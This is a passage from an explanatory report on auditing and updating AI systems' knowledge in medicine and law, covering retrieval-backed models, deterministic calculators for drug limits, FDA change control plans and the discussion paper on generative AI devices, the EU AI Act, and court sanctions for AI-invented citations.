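The small model nearly matched the large one, although about two thirds of the facts in the biographies it wrote lacked support. The comparison somewhat favours the small model because it was trained only on Wikipedia, which suits these tests. The database held 54.6 million entries.

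Switching the database off shows how much the model depends on it and what remains in the weights. Without the database, the model still completed 38.5% of the statements. It may have guessed some from context, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the model. General knowledge, such as the fact that people have a birthplace, is meant to stay there.

Deleting entries worked well in a test with 200 invented authors. After the researchers removed the entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's responses about that material from those of a model that had never seen it. The model's other abilities did not suffer.

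### Billions of entries

The pattern of subject, relation and value suits birth dates better than drug rules such as "Do not start metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, but weigh the benefits and risks for patients already taking it." *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead stores pieces of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. The model marks where it needs a fact, and the program searches with the model's internal vector at that point rather than with a written query.

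Their largest database held 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and other web pages. A model with 360 million weights predicted ordinary web text much better with it than with a database made from Wikipedia alone. For the tests of factual knowledge, they used the Wikipedia database, which had about 240 million entries. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model scored 21.7% with this database, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 1.3%. With the database switched off, the first model's score fell to 0.5%. On the easier task of completing statements, it still scored 33.3% without the database, compared with 54.5% with it.

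Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In a sample of 100 questions about obscure subjects, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it retrieved the wrong text, and in 12 it never looked up the fact it needed. It misused a correct passage only once. Forcing the model to search before every answer corrected 101 of 1,399 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

The change has drawbacks as well as benefits for an auditor. Anyone can read the retrieved text and trace it to its source, but the query is now a list of numbers that people can't read. When no entry is similar enough, the model answers from its weights, but a hospital would want it to stop. Because software created the entries, many contain mistakes. Feldman and colleagues used another AI model to check a sample of 790 annotations and found that 76% were correct in every respect.

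The size of the database also makes corrections harder. Co-LMLM creates an entry for each marked mention of a fact, so metformin's old creatinine limit could appear in hundreds of entries, and a pharmacist would have to find and change them all. A hospital's own database of a few thousand checked entries would be far easier to keep correct, but nobody has yet shown that a model trained to consult a database can match the general ability of a leading commercial system.

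### Admitting a change only after it passes tests

A mistaken entry takes effect as soon as someone saves it, so a hospital needs a rule for accepting changes. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a precise rule for a system that stores instructions for playing text games and controlling simulated robots. When a task fails, a language model proposes a change to one part of the store. A conventional program then checks the change's format and runs focused tests of the problem it should fix and protected tests of behaviour that should stay the same.

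Let *K* be the current store and *K*′ the proposed one, and let *F* and *P* be their scores on the focused and protected tests. The program accepts the change if

*F*(*K*′) > *F*(*K*) and *P*(*K*′) ≥ *P*(*K*)

The system also accepts a change that leaves *F* the same but improves a measure chosen beforehand, such as the number of wasted steps. It records the evidence for each accepted change, and the developers can reverse the change later. It also logs rejected proposals, so an auditor can see what they were and why they were rejected.

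In one example, an agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, and the proposed repair was a rule to open the cabinet first. The focused tests used closed cabinets, and the protected tests checked that the agent could still use open cabinets and pick up objects. With its finished store, the system completed all 134 games in one household benchmark and 52% of the tasks in an online-shopping benchmark.

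For metformin, the focused tests would be the pharmacist's list of questions that depend on the new limit. The protected tests would include other drugs' kidney limits and questions about what the label said in 2014. If *P* is an average, it can hide new errors, so a hospital would have to tighten the rule by requiring every protected question to pass separately. Cao and colleagues also had an advantage that a hospital would lack, because a conventional program carries out their stored instructions. A hospital's entries still pass through a language model, which can fail a test on one run and pass it on the next.

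## Leaving exact steps to a conventional program

A language model that reads the right limit from a database may still misapply it when answering a doctor. For some questions, a hospital can prevent this by writing the limit into ordinary program code. The language model reads the patient's notes and talks to the doctor, while the program checks whether the patient is above or below the limit.

### The metformin limits as a program

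The FDA's 2016 rules for starting and continuing metformin fit in five lines. The program works down the list and stops at the first line that applies:

```
no recent eGFR on record          -> "Measure eGFR first"
eGFR below 30                     -> "Must not take metformin"
eGFR below 45, already taking it  -> "Weigh benefits and risks of continuing"
eGFR 45 or below, not taking it   -> "Do not start metformin"
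anything else                     -> "Kidney function allows metformin"
```

When a doctor asks whether a patient can have metformin, the system takes four steps:

1. The language model recognises that this rule applies.
2. It looks in the notes for the latest eGFR and for whether the patient already takes the drug, and enters both in a form.
3. The program runs the rule on the form.
4. The language model reports the result.

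If the FDA changed a limit, a programmer would update the number in the code, and every question that reached the rule would get the new result, however the doctor worded it. The rules for other drugs are in separate code and would stay the same. A pharmacist can also check the whole rule against the notice, because whole-number eGFRs from 1 to 150 and two kinds of patient make only 300 cases.

Whoever writes the code must also settle cases that the notice leaves open. For example, a new patient with an eGFR of exactly 45 could fall on either side of the limit. The code above treats 45 as too low to start the drug, and a pharmacist should approve that choice.

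The language model can still make mistakes before and after the program runs. If a patient's eGFR was 52 last year and 27 last week, and the model enters 52, the program will apply the limit correctly to the wrong number and allow the drug. If the program calculates eGFR from creatinine, the model may also confuse the units, because many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre rather than milligrams per decilitre (1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L). After the program runs, the model may misstate the result, for example by turning "Do not start metformin" into "She should stop taking metformin". Showing the doctor the program's own sentence prevents this.

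*LabFactory* (2026) describes a system that checks units and plausibility and has the model re-extract doubtful inputs. This check would catch a creatinine of 133 milligrams per decilitre, but it would miss an eGFR of 52 from last year because that value is plausible.

### An insulin calculator that holds a conversation

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker, UpDoc (2026), calls it the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, but the phrase "language model" does not appear in the FDA's published documents on the product. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, left open whether the company's June 2026 announcement referred to the December clearance or a later one. The law firm Steptoe takes the announcement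 to refer to the December clearance.

The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes a web portal for doctors, an app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". In the portal, the doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose and the response to symptoms. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or typing, and can also connect a glucose meter. The software calculates the next dose from these data and the doctor's settings.

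No adjustment exceeds 20% unless the doctor specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Steptoe describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm and says the language model handles the conversation. If so, as Innolitics points out, the main risk is that the model passes the wrong facts to the algorithm. With a target range of 80 to 130, a patient who says "115" needs no increase, but if the model records 150, the algorithm may raise the dose. The cap limits the harm from one such error. The FDA's public documents don't give an error rate for the conversation or identify the model or its version.

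UpDoc used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was d-Nav, which calculates a patient's next insulin dose from glucose readings and a doctor's prescription. The FDA accepted that the two have the same intended use, although UpDoc adds conversation, symptom reports and the lock. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database therefore lists UpDoc as "Calculator, Drug Dose".

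For the clearance, the company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. It points instead to an earlier trial that its founders led at Stanford, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice assistant or usual care for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach their best insulin dose, while fewer than half of those in usual care did so within the 56 days. At the end, blood glucose was under control for 81% of patients with the assistant and 25% of those in usual care. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

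That assistant ran on Amazon's Alexa and followed fixed rules. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) notes that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. The trial is therefore evidence for frequent dose changes under a doctor's protocol, but not for a language model's ability to record what patients say. It was also small, relied mostly on self-reported data, and may have overestimated the benefit because glucose levels rose in the comparison group.

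The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make certain kinds of change without a new submission:

- default settings and definitions, such as the highest dose a doctor can configure
- supported insulin products
- dosing options, such as sliding scales
- the interface, including new languages
- ways of entering data, such as a new glucose monitor or voice commands

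According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all of the company's automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no incorrect unit conversions. A company can show this for a glucose meter that sends numbers, but doing so for speech is much harder because nobody can list everything that patients might say.

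### How often models extract the wrong values

The best measurements come from MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions that can be answered using a medical calculator, such as one that computes a risk score or an equivalent drug dose. Its corrected version has 1,100 test cases, 20 for each of 55 calculators.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each calculator from published descriptions. A small Qwen model then extracted the inputs from each note. It got 97.47% of the inputs right, but only 86.73% of the final answers were correct. The same small model scored 69.46% when the researchers trained it to give the answers itself.

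The gap between 97% and 87% is partly because a calculator needs about six inputs on average. If mistakes were independent, all six inputs would be right in about 86% of cases (0.9747⁶). But wrong inputs caused only 80 wrong answers, or 7% of cases, so mistakes probably clustered in the same notes or didn't affect the result. The other 66 wrong answers came from the programs GPT-5.5 wrote.

In one case, the notes listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the model did not infer that the patient had high cholesterol, and a heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. In another, the model extracted everything correctly, but the program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program converted the wrong steroid and gave a dose of 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.03. GPT-5.5 had tested each program on only eight examples. Such a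 fault in a program occurs every time the same input comes up, as the Pentium's did, and a programmer can find and fix it.

A case that the system answered correctly shows how easily a value could end up in the wrong field. The patient was an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kilograms and had a creatinine of 1.4. The question asked for his creatinine clearance, an older estimate of kidney function:

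(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 millilitres per minute

The metformin limits are based on eGFR, which is about 49 for this man by the standard 2021 equation. If a model entered 25 as his eGFR, the program would forbid a drug that the notice allows.

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, separated extraction from calculation. They wrote 22 of the calculators by hand, covering 440 of the 1,100 cases, and compared them with other arrangements on those cases. The two columns are for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

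| Who calculates | Formula and inputs | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written calculator | Both correct | 100% | 100% |
| Hand-written calculator | Model extracts the inputs | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Program the model writes for each case | Both supplied | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| The model itself | Both supplied | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| Program the model writes for each case | Model recalls the formula and extracts the inputs | 39.6% | 57.6% |

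With a checked calculator, extraction errors made only about 3% of answers wrong. But the 22 calculators mostly use explicit measurements and dates, and none computes a score that depends on judging a patient's history. When the models wrote their own programs, the remaining mistakes included converting units unnecessarily.

The formulas also need checking. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues corrected 28 of the 55 formula descriptions they had first supplied, which were wrong or incomplete. They also flagged 16 of the benchmark's calculators because they doubted the version, the use or a coefficient. Current guidelines have replaced four of the 16, but the benchmark still marks the old result as correct. A program will apply an outdated formula as reliably as a current one, so each formula needs a recorded source and date.

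### Laws and policies as code

Programmers can treat statutes in the same way. Catala, a programming language for this purpose, lets them write a general rule followed by its exceptions, as legislators often do.

Language models can also do the translation. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 translated four sets of written rules into formal logic. For each question, another model extracted the facts without seeing the rules, and a conventional program worked out the answer. The table gives the range across four extraction models. The middle column shows how the same models did when they read the rules and answered directly, without a worked example.

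| Rules | Model answers directly | Program applies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| US income tax | 0–7% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

On tax, all four models scored exactly 31%, although the largest had about 15 times as many weights as the smallest. This suggests that the translated rules limited the scores more than the extraction did, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. On workplace conduct, the program did not consistently help, because the hard part is deciding whether someone's behaviour fits a description, and the language model has to make that decision during extraction.

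After *Loper Bright*, a program could easily record that *Chevron*'s Clean Air Act holding still stands. But to handle an agency's new reading of an old statute, a programmer would have to pick one of the three interpretations that the Fourth Circuit left open, and the program would present a disputed legal opinion as a calculation. It would be safer for the program to return "unsettled in this circuit".

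### Checking an answer against a policy

Formal rules can also be used to check an answer that a language model has already written. Amazon Web Services sells a tool for this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model turns a policy document into logical rules, which an expert can review. When a chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a conventional program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

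In "Your patient can take metformin because her eGFR is 40", the premise is that her eGFR is 40 and the conclusion is that she can take metformin. The solver would find that the conclusion does not follow from the premise, because it also depends on whether she already takes the drug. The solver can produce one case where the answer is right and one where it is wrong, and the chatbot can use these to revise its answer.

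AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company's own researchers give more detail. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as

1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

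The tool approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, but it approved only 179 answers in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It also withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. A tool that approved nothing would score 100% on a measure that counts only wrong approvals. An and colleagues recognise this and also report the share of correct answers approved. They argue that a company can send unapproved answers back for revision or to a person.

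Nobody had reviewed the translated rules in that test. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the tool approved none of 18 wrong answers and 20 of 44 correct ones. By the formula for a clean test run, approving none of 18 wrong answers is still compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while making their corrections. No independent test of these figures appears to be public.

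The review also showed why translating rules into code is difficult. The airline offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. Elsewhere, the software had turned a general rule into code but left out the exceptions, which came later in the document.

A correct translation can still leave out a fact that the policy has no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the tool might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, if a metformin policy has no variable for contrast scans, the tool could approve continuing the drug on the day of a scan. The tool reports its findings but does not block an answer, so the hospital has to decide how to act on those findings.

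### Why mathematical proofs are easier to certify

Mathematicians can use a program such as Lean to check a proof written in a formal language. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. *Position* (2026) emphasises that the kernel gives the same guarantee regardless of who or what proposed the step. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a language model's proof without trusting the model.

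The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean, therefore separately measures whether the system judges a step correctly and whether the translation preserves what the student wrote. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof and stays fixed once people have checked it, and other mathematicians have often already formalized the definitions it uses.

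A hospital has to translate the rule once and the patient's circumstances every time. Lean could prove that the metformin program never allows the drug for a patient whose eGFR is below 30, but not that 27 is this patient's latest value, that the laboratory measured it properly or that the FDA chose the right limit. If three models all misread a note in the same way, the solver's logic will be valid, but its conclusion will be based on the misreading.

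### Questions that no rule covers

The program can answer only questions that someone has written a rule for. The calculators that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues wrote by hand gave no answer in 660 of the 1,100 cases. The metformin program cannot determine whether to halve the dose at an eGFR of 40, as Inzucchi did, or how to weigh the drug against a frail patient's other illnesses.

Even if a program can apply the right rule perfectly, the model still has to choose that rule. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, gave models multiple-choice questions about which medical calculator suited a situation. On a sample of 100 questions, OpenAI's o1 chose correctly 66% of the time, while two people averaged 79.5%. Newer models may do better.

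A hospital could use the language model for cases its hand-written rules don't cover. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues supplied the right formulas and inputs, then used their own calculators where they could and programs written by the larger Qwen model elsewhere. With this combination, 91% of all answers were correct. All the errors were in the 660 cases without a hand-written calculator, where about one answer in seven was wrong. They recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, using a program written by the model where none does, and giving no answer where neither can be trusted. Doctors would need to see which method produced an answer, because it could be worded just as confidently whether it came from a checked rule or from code the model had just written.

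## What medicine and law require when a system changes

A hospital that replaces a drug limit in its software may need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally seek a new authorisation when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Courts hold the lawyer responsible for each document, whatever software helped write it. They have no comparable procedure for the tools lawyers use.

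### Changes approved in advance

A language model that needed a new FDA submission for every revised drug label would always be out of date. Congress addressed this in 2022 by authorising predetermined change control plans, like the one for UpDoc's insulin app, which let the FDA approve later changes when it approves the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, shown here for an imaginary system that advises doctors on drugs.

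| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to check | New kidney-function limits for listed drugs when the FDA revises a label |
| Modification protocol | The data, training, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the company will release and monitor it | The pharmacist's list of dependent questions, a separate test on other drugs, and a rule for withdrawing the update |
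| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Which patients gain or lose access to metformin, and what ten updates in a row might do |

If a change fails a test in the protocol, the company should record the failure and not release the change. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan for updating drug limits to make the system diagnose kidney disease. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the company must make the changes exactly as planned.

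The plan partly serves the same purpose as the declared scope in Usama and Qadir's certificates, because the company commits itself before it knows how the update will turn out. It also covers several of the requirements for a correction. But the company proposes the pass marks, which the FDA accepts or rejects, and the three-part structure sets no limit on how many unrelated answers an update may change. A company could propose a limit on this leakage as one of its tests.

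The harder problem is describing a future correction precisely. If a company in 2015 had planned for "new values of the creatinine limit", its plan would not have covered the 2016 switch to eGFR. A broader description, such as "any change to a drug's kidney rules", would have covered the switch, but the FDA would have known much less about what it was approving.

These plans suit changes that a company makes, tests and then releases. A system that keeps learning from its users changes without pausing for tests. The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that the FDA had not approved a device of that kind as of November 2024.

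### Examining a device like a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington expects formal policy to take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later. In between, it developed policy through individual decisions, accepting the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

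It isn't clear how many such devices are already on the market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. But UpDoc's maker describes its cleared insulin app as using large language models.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates each function of a device on how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the most detailed public account of the paper, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low on both measures. Advising a patient how to adjust insulin rates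 high even though the device only supplies words. When a device acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection rates below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Under this scheme, "The 2016 notice sets the limit at an eGFR of 30" would count as information, while "Stop taking your metformin today" would direct the patient to act. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the second sentence would not make it less directive. A conversation can drift from informing to directing, so the FDA is considering testing whole conversations. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

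A device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs to test one by one. The FDA suggests evaluating it first through benchmarking and then through clinical confirmation, an approach borrowed from medical education. Medical students take examinations, practise under supervision and face further assessment during their careers, but they are not tested on every patient they might meet.

Benchmarking means testing the device on large sets of prepared questions and cases, without patients. The test covers the finished product as users will see it, including its instructions, search tools and safety filters, not just the underlying model. The paper lists ten areas, and a company would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. Several of these areas match problems from the metformin example.

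| Area in the FDA's paper | What it includes | A question it suggests for metformin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drugs a patient must not take, interactions | Does the device state the 2016 limits? |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, reaching a conclusion too early | Does it ask whether the patient already takes the drug? |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses that depend on kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | Does it notice that a creatinine of 133 must be in other units? |
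| Calibration | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Does it present the old creatinine limit as current? |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations | Does it still give 30 on the tenth attempt? |
| Keeping to its scope | Attempts to manipulate it, and refusing too often | Does it decline to discuss metformin at all? |

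This is much closer to what an auditor needs than one score on a medical examination. The paper also calls for methods and pass marks fixed in advance, and for markers who are independent of both the device company and the model's developer. It expects the same independence of a language model that marks answers, but organisational independence may not be enough. Two models from different companies may have learned the same outdated limit from the same websites, and the marker would then approve the device's mistake.

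When an answer has no single correct version, such as a summary of a patient's options, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Comparison with a median clinician would work poorly for fixed facts. Many doctors disregarded metformin's old warnings, so a device could match the median doctor and still misstate the label. Where a dated document gives the answer, an auditor should check the device's answer against that document.

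Clinical confirmation then tests the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, and a company would not always need the last:

- The company runs the device on records of past patients.
- The device works alongside live care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
- Trained actors play patients.
- Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
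- The company runs a study in which the device affects care, sometimes with patients assigned at random.

Shadow deployment could be useful for updates as well as new devices. A hospital could use it to measure an updated model's leakage while doctors see only the current model's answers.

### Testing again after a change

Test results from before the launch could serve as a baseline. When the device changes, the company would repeat the same tests, and a change control plan could set out the procedure. The FDA also describes periodically re-testing devices that nobody has deliberately changed, having independent clinicians review real conversations, and monitoring for gradual decline.

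Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three sources of change: the device company may update or retrain its software, the model may evolve in use, or the supplier of the underlying model may update it. The FDA is considering controls ranging from keeping internal records to getting permission before a change takes effect.

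Repeating a capability test can show that a device still meets the pass mark, but some of its answers may have changed even if the score has not. A company that keeps the answer to every question, and not just the total score, can compare the answers one by one without further testing. That comparison would give some evidence on Containment, at least for the questions in the test.

Supplier updates are the most awkward case because the device company may not know about them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a supplier's model may control what the device refuses to answer, its content policies, its output format and which version is running. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards, and the FDA asks companies how they would detect such updates.

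Innolitics proposed in 2024 that a company could repeat a performance test every night. This would probably catch a large change, such as a switch to a different model. It is much less likely to catch a small one. Suppose an update changes the answer to one question in 10,000 and the nightly test contains 500 questions chosen at random. The probability that the test includes at least one affected question is

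1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the company repeats the same 500 questions each night, the probability stays at 4.9% however many nights pass. With 500 fresh questions each night, it would reach about 78% after 30 nights, but someone would have to supply reference answers for 15,000 questions or keep an old copy of the system for comparison. Most of this effort is unnecessary if the supplier gives notice of each update.

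The FDA's other idea is a voluntary master file. The developer of a model would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

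A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product works. The larger doubt is whether developers would take part. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers gains little from filing papers for a few device makers, and the FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose" in its question on the subject. A commitment to give notice helps only if the notice arrives early enough for the device company to re-test and the old version stays available in the meantime.

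### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. One dispute is over comparing AI systems with doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to "competency" as a standard because the word implies general, human-like ability. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device companies and model developers, wants each system tested on specific tasks under the conditions of its intended use, with a statement of where it is unreliable.

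The Chamber has the better argument on corrections to facts. A pharmacist needs to know whether the device applies the new metformin limit, and a grade for clinical knowledge doesn't show this. But the two approaches overlap more than their wording suggests, because the FDA's ten areas consist mostly of specific tasks.

The Chamber also asks for objective rules for placing a device on each axis, with worked examples. Without them, it argues, two companies could describe similar devices differently, and a sharp boundary between categories would encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of the risk. It opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it, and would consider who reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

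Adrienne Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, doubts that the new vocabulary adds much. Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its users' needs. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write the specification that determines the pass marks. This is the Reference requirement in engineering terms. A company can't derive a meaningful pass mark for questions about metformin unless it has stated which label its device should follow, in which country and on which date.

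The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells the services that such a company would need and has campaigned for this change since 2024, but it is right that a study of one version provides limited evidence about later ones.

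The objection is that patients bear the risk until monitoring finds a problem, and monitoring works only when someone notices errors. A patient who wrongly stays on metformin may suffer no harm for months, and nothing in the log will show that the answer was wrong. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Current quality rules also require a company to verify a device again when its design changes, but a device can get worse without a design change.

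Doctors and developers disagree about who should check medical AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening". She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

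These positions are older than the discussion paper. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the same division between AdvaMed, which represents device companies and considers the FDA's powers sufficient, and the American College of Radiology, which wants new procedures. Some lawyers quoted in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and a device that an agency examines like a doctor doesn't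 fit clearly into either system.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its own version of the change control plan. Before a company can sell a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

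For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes that the company determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The company must have described these changes at the first assessment and included them in its technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The exemption explicitly covers learning systems, whereas American practice has so far centred on updates that a company tests before release. But the European text is much less specific than the FDA's guidance about what a company's protocol must contain, and a change like the one from creatinine to eGFR is just as hard to foresee.

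The Act as adopted covers many medical devices that contain AI, and systems that help judges research and interpret the law. It does not class a research tool as high-risk merely because a lawyer uses it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, which include the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

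### Courts check what lawyers file

In the United States, no regulator approves legal research tools before lawyers use them, and nobody has to notify a court when a tool changes. The safeguard is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. This duty is the same whether the research came from a book, a junior colleague or a chatbot.

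The best-known failures involve cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief with decisions invented by ChatGPT and stood by them after the other side could not find them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. By December 2025 it contained more than 700 decisions from around the world, most of them from that year. We can infer little from this number about how often the tools fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations passed unnoticed.

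Judges have imposed heavier penalties as cases of fabricated citations have multiplied. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. It refused to award the opposing side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not reported the fabrications. The High Court in London warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who file false citations may face contempt proceedings. In another case heard with *Ayinde*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research.

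An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because anyone with a legal database can search for it. That check won't catch a brief that applies *Chevron* deference by citing a real 1995 decision, or one that accurately quotes a case that is no longer binding. Courts sanction these mistakes less often, partly because lawyers made them long before chatbots and partly because an outdated argument may look weak rather than false.

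The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect their clients' confidences and correct false statements to a court. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading the documents and found the summaries accurate.

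This is reasonable, but it assumes that the tool in use is the same one that was tested, which the opinion leaves to the lawyer to ensure. If the provider changes the model after the test, the results apply to a different system. A lawyer who follows the opinion's example would do well to record the version and date of the test, and to repeat at least part of it after an update.

### Machine output as evidence

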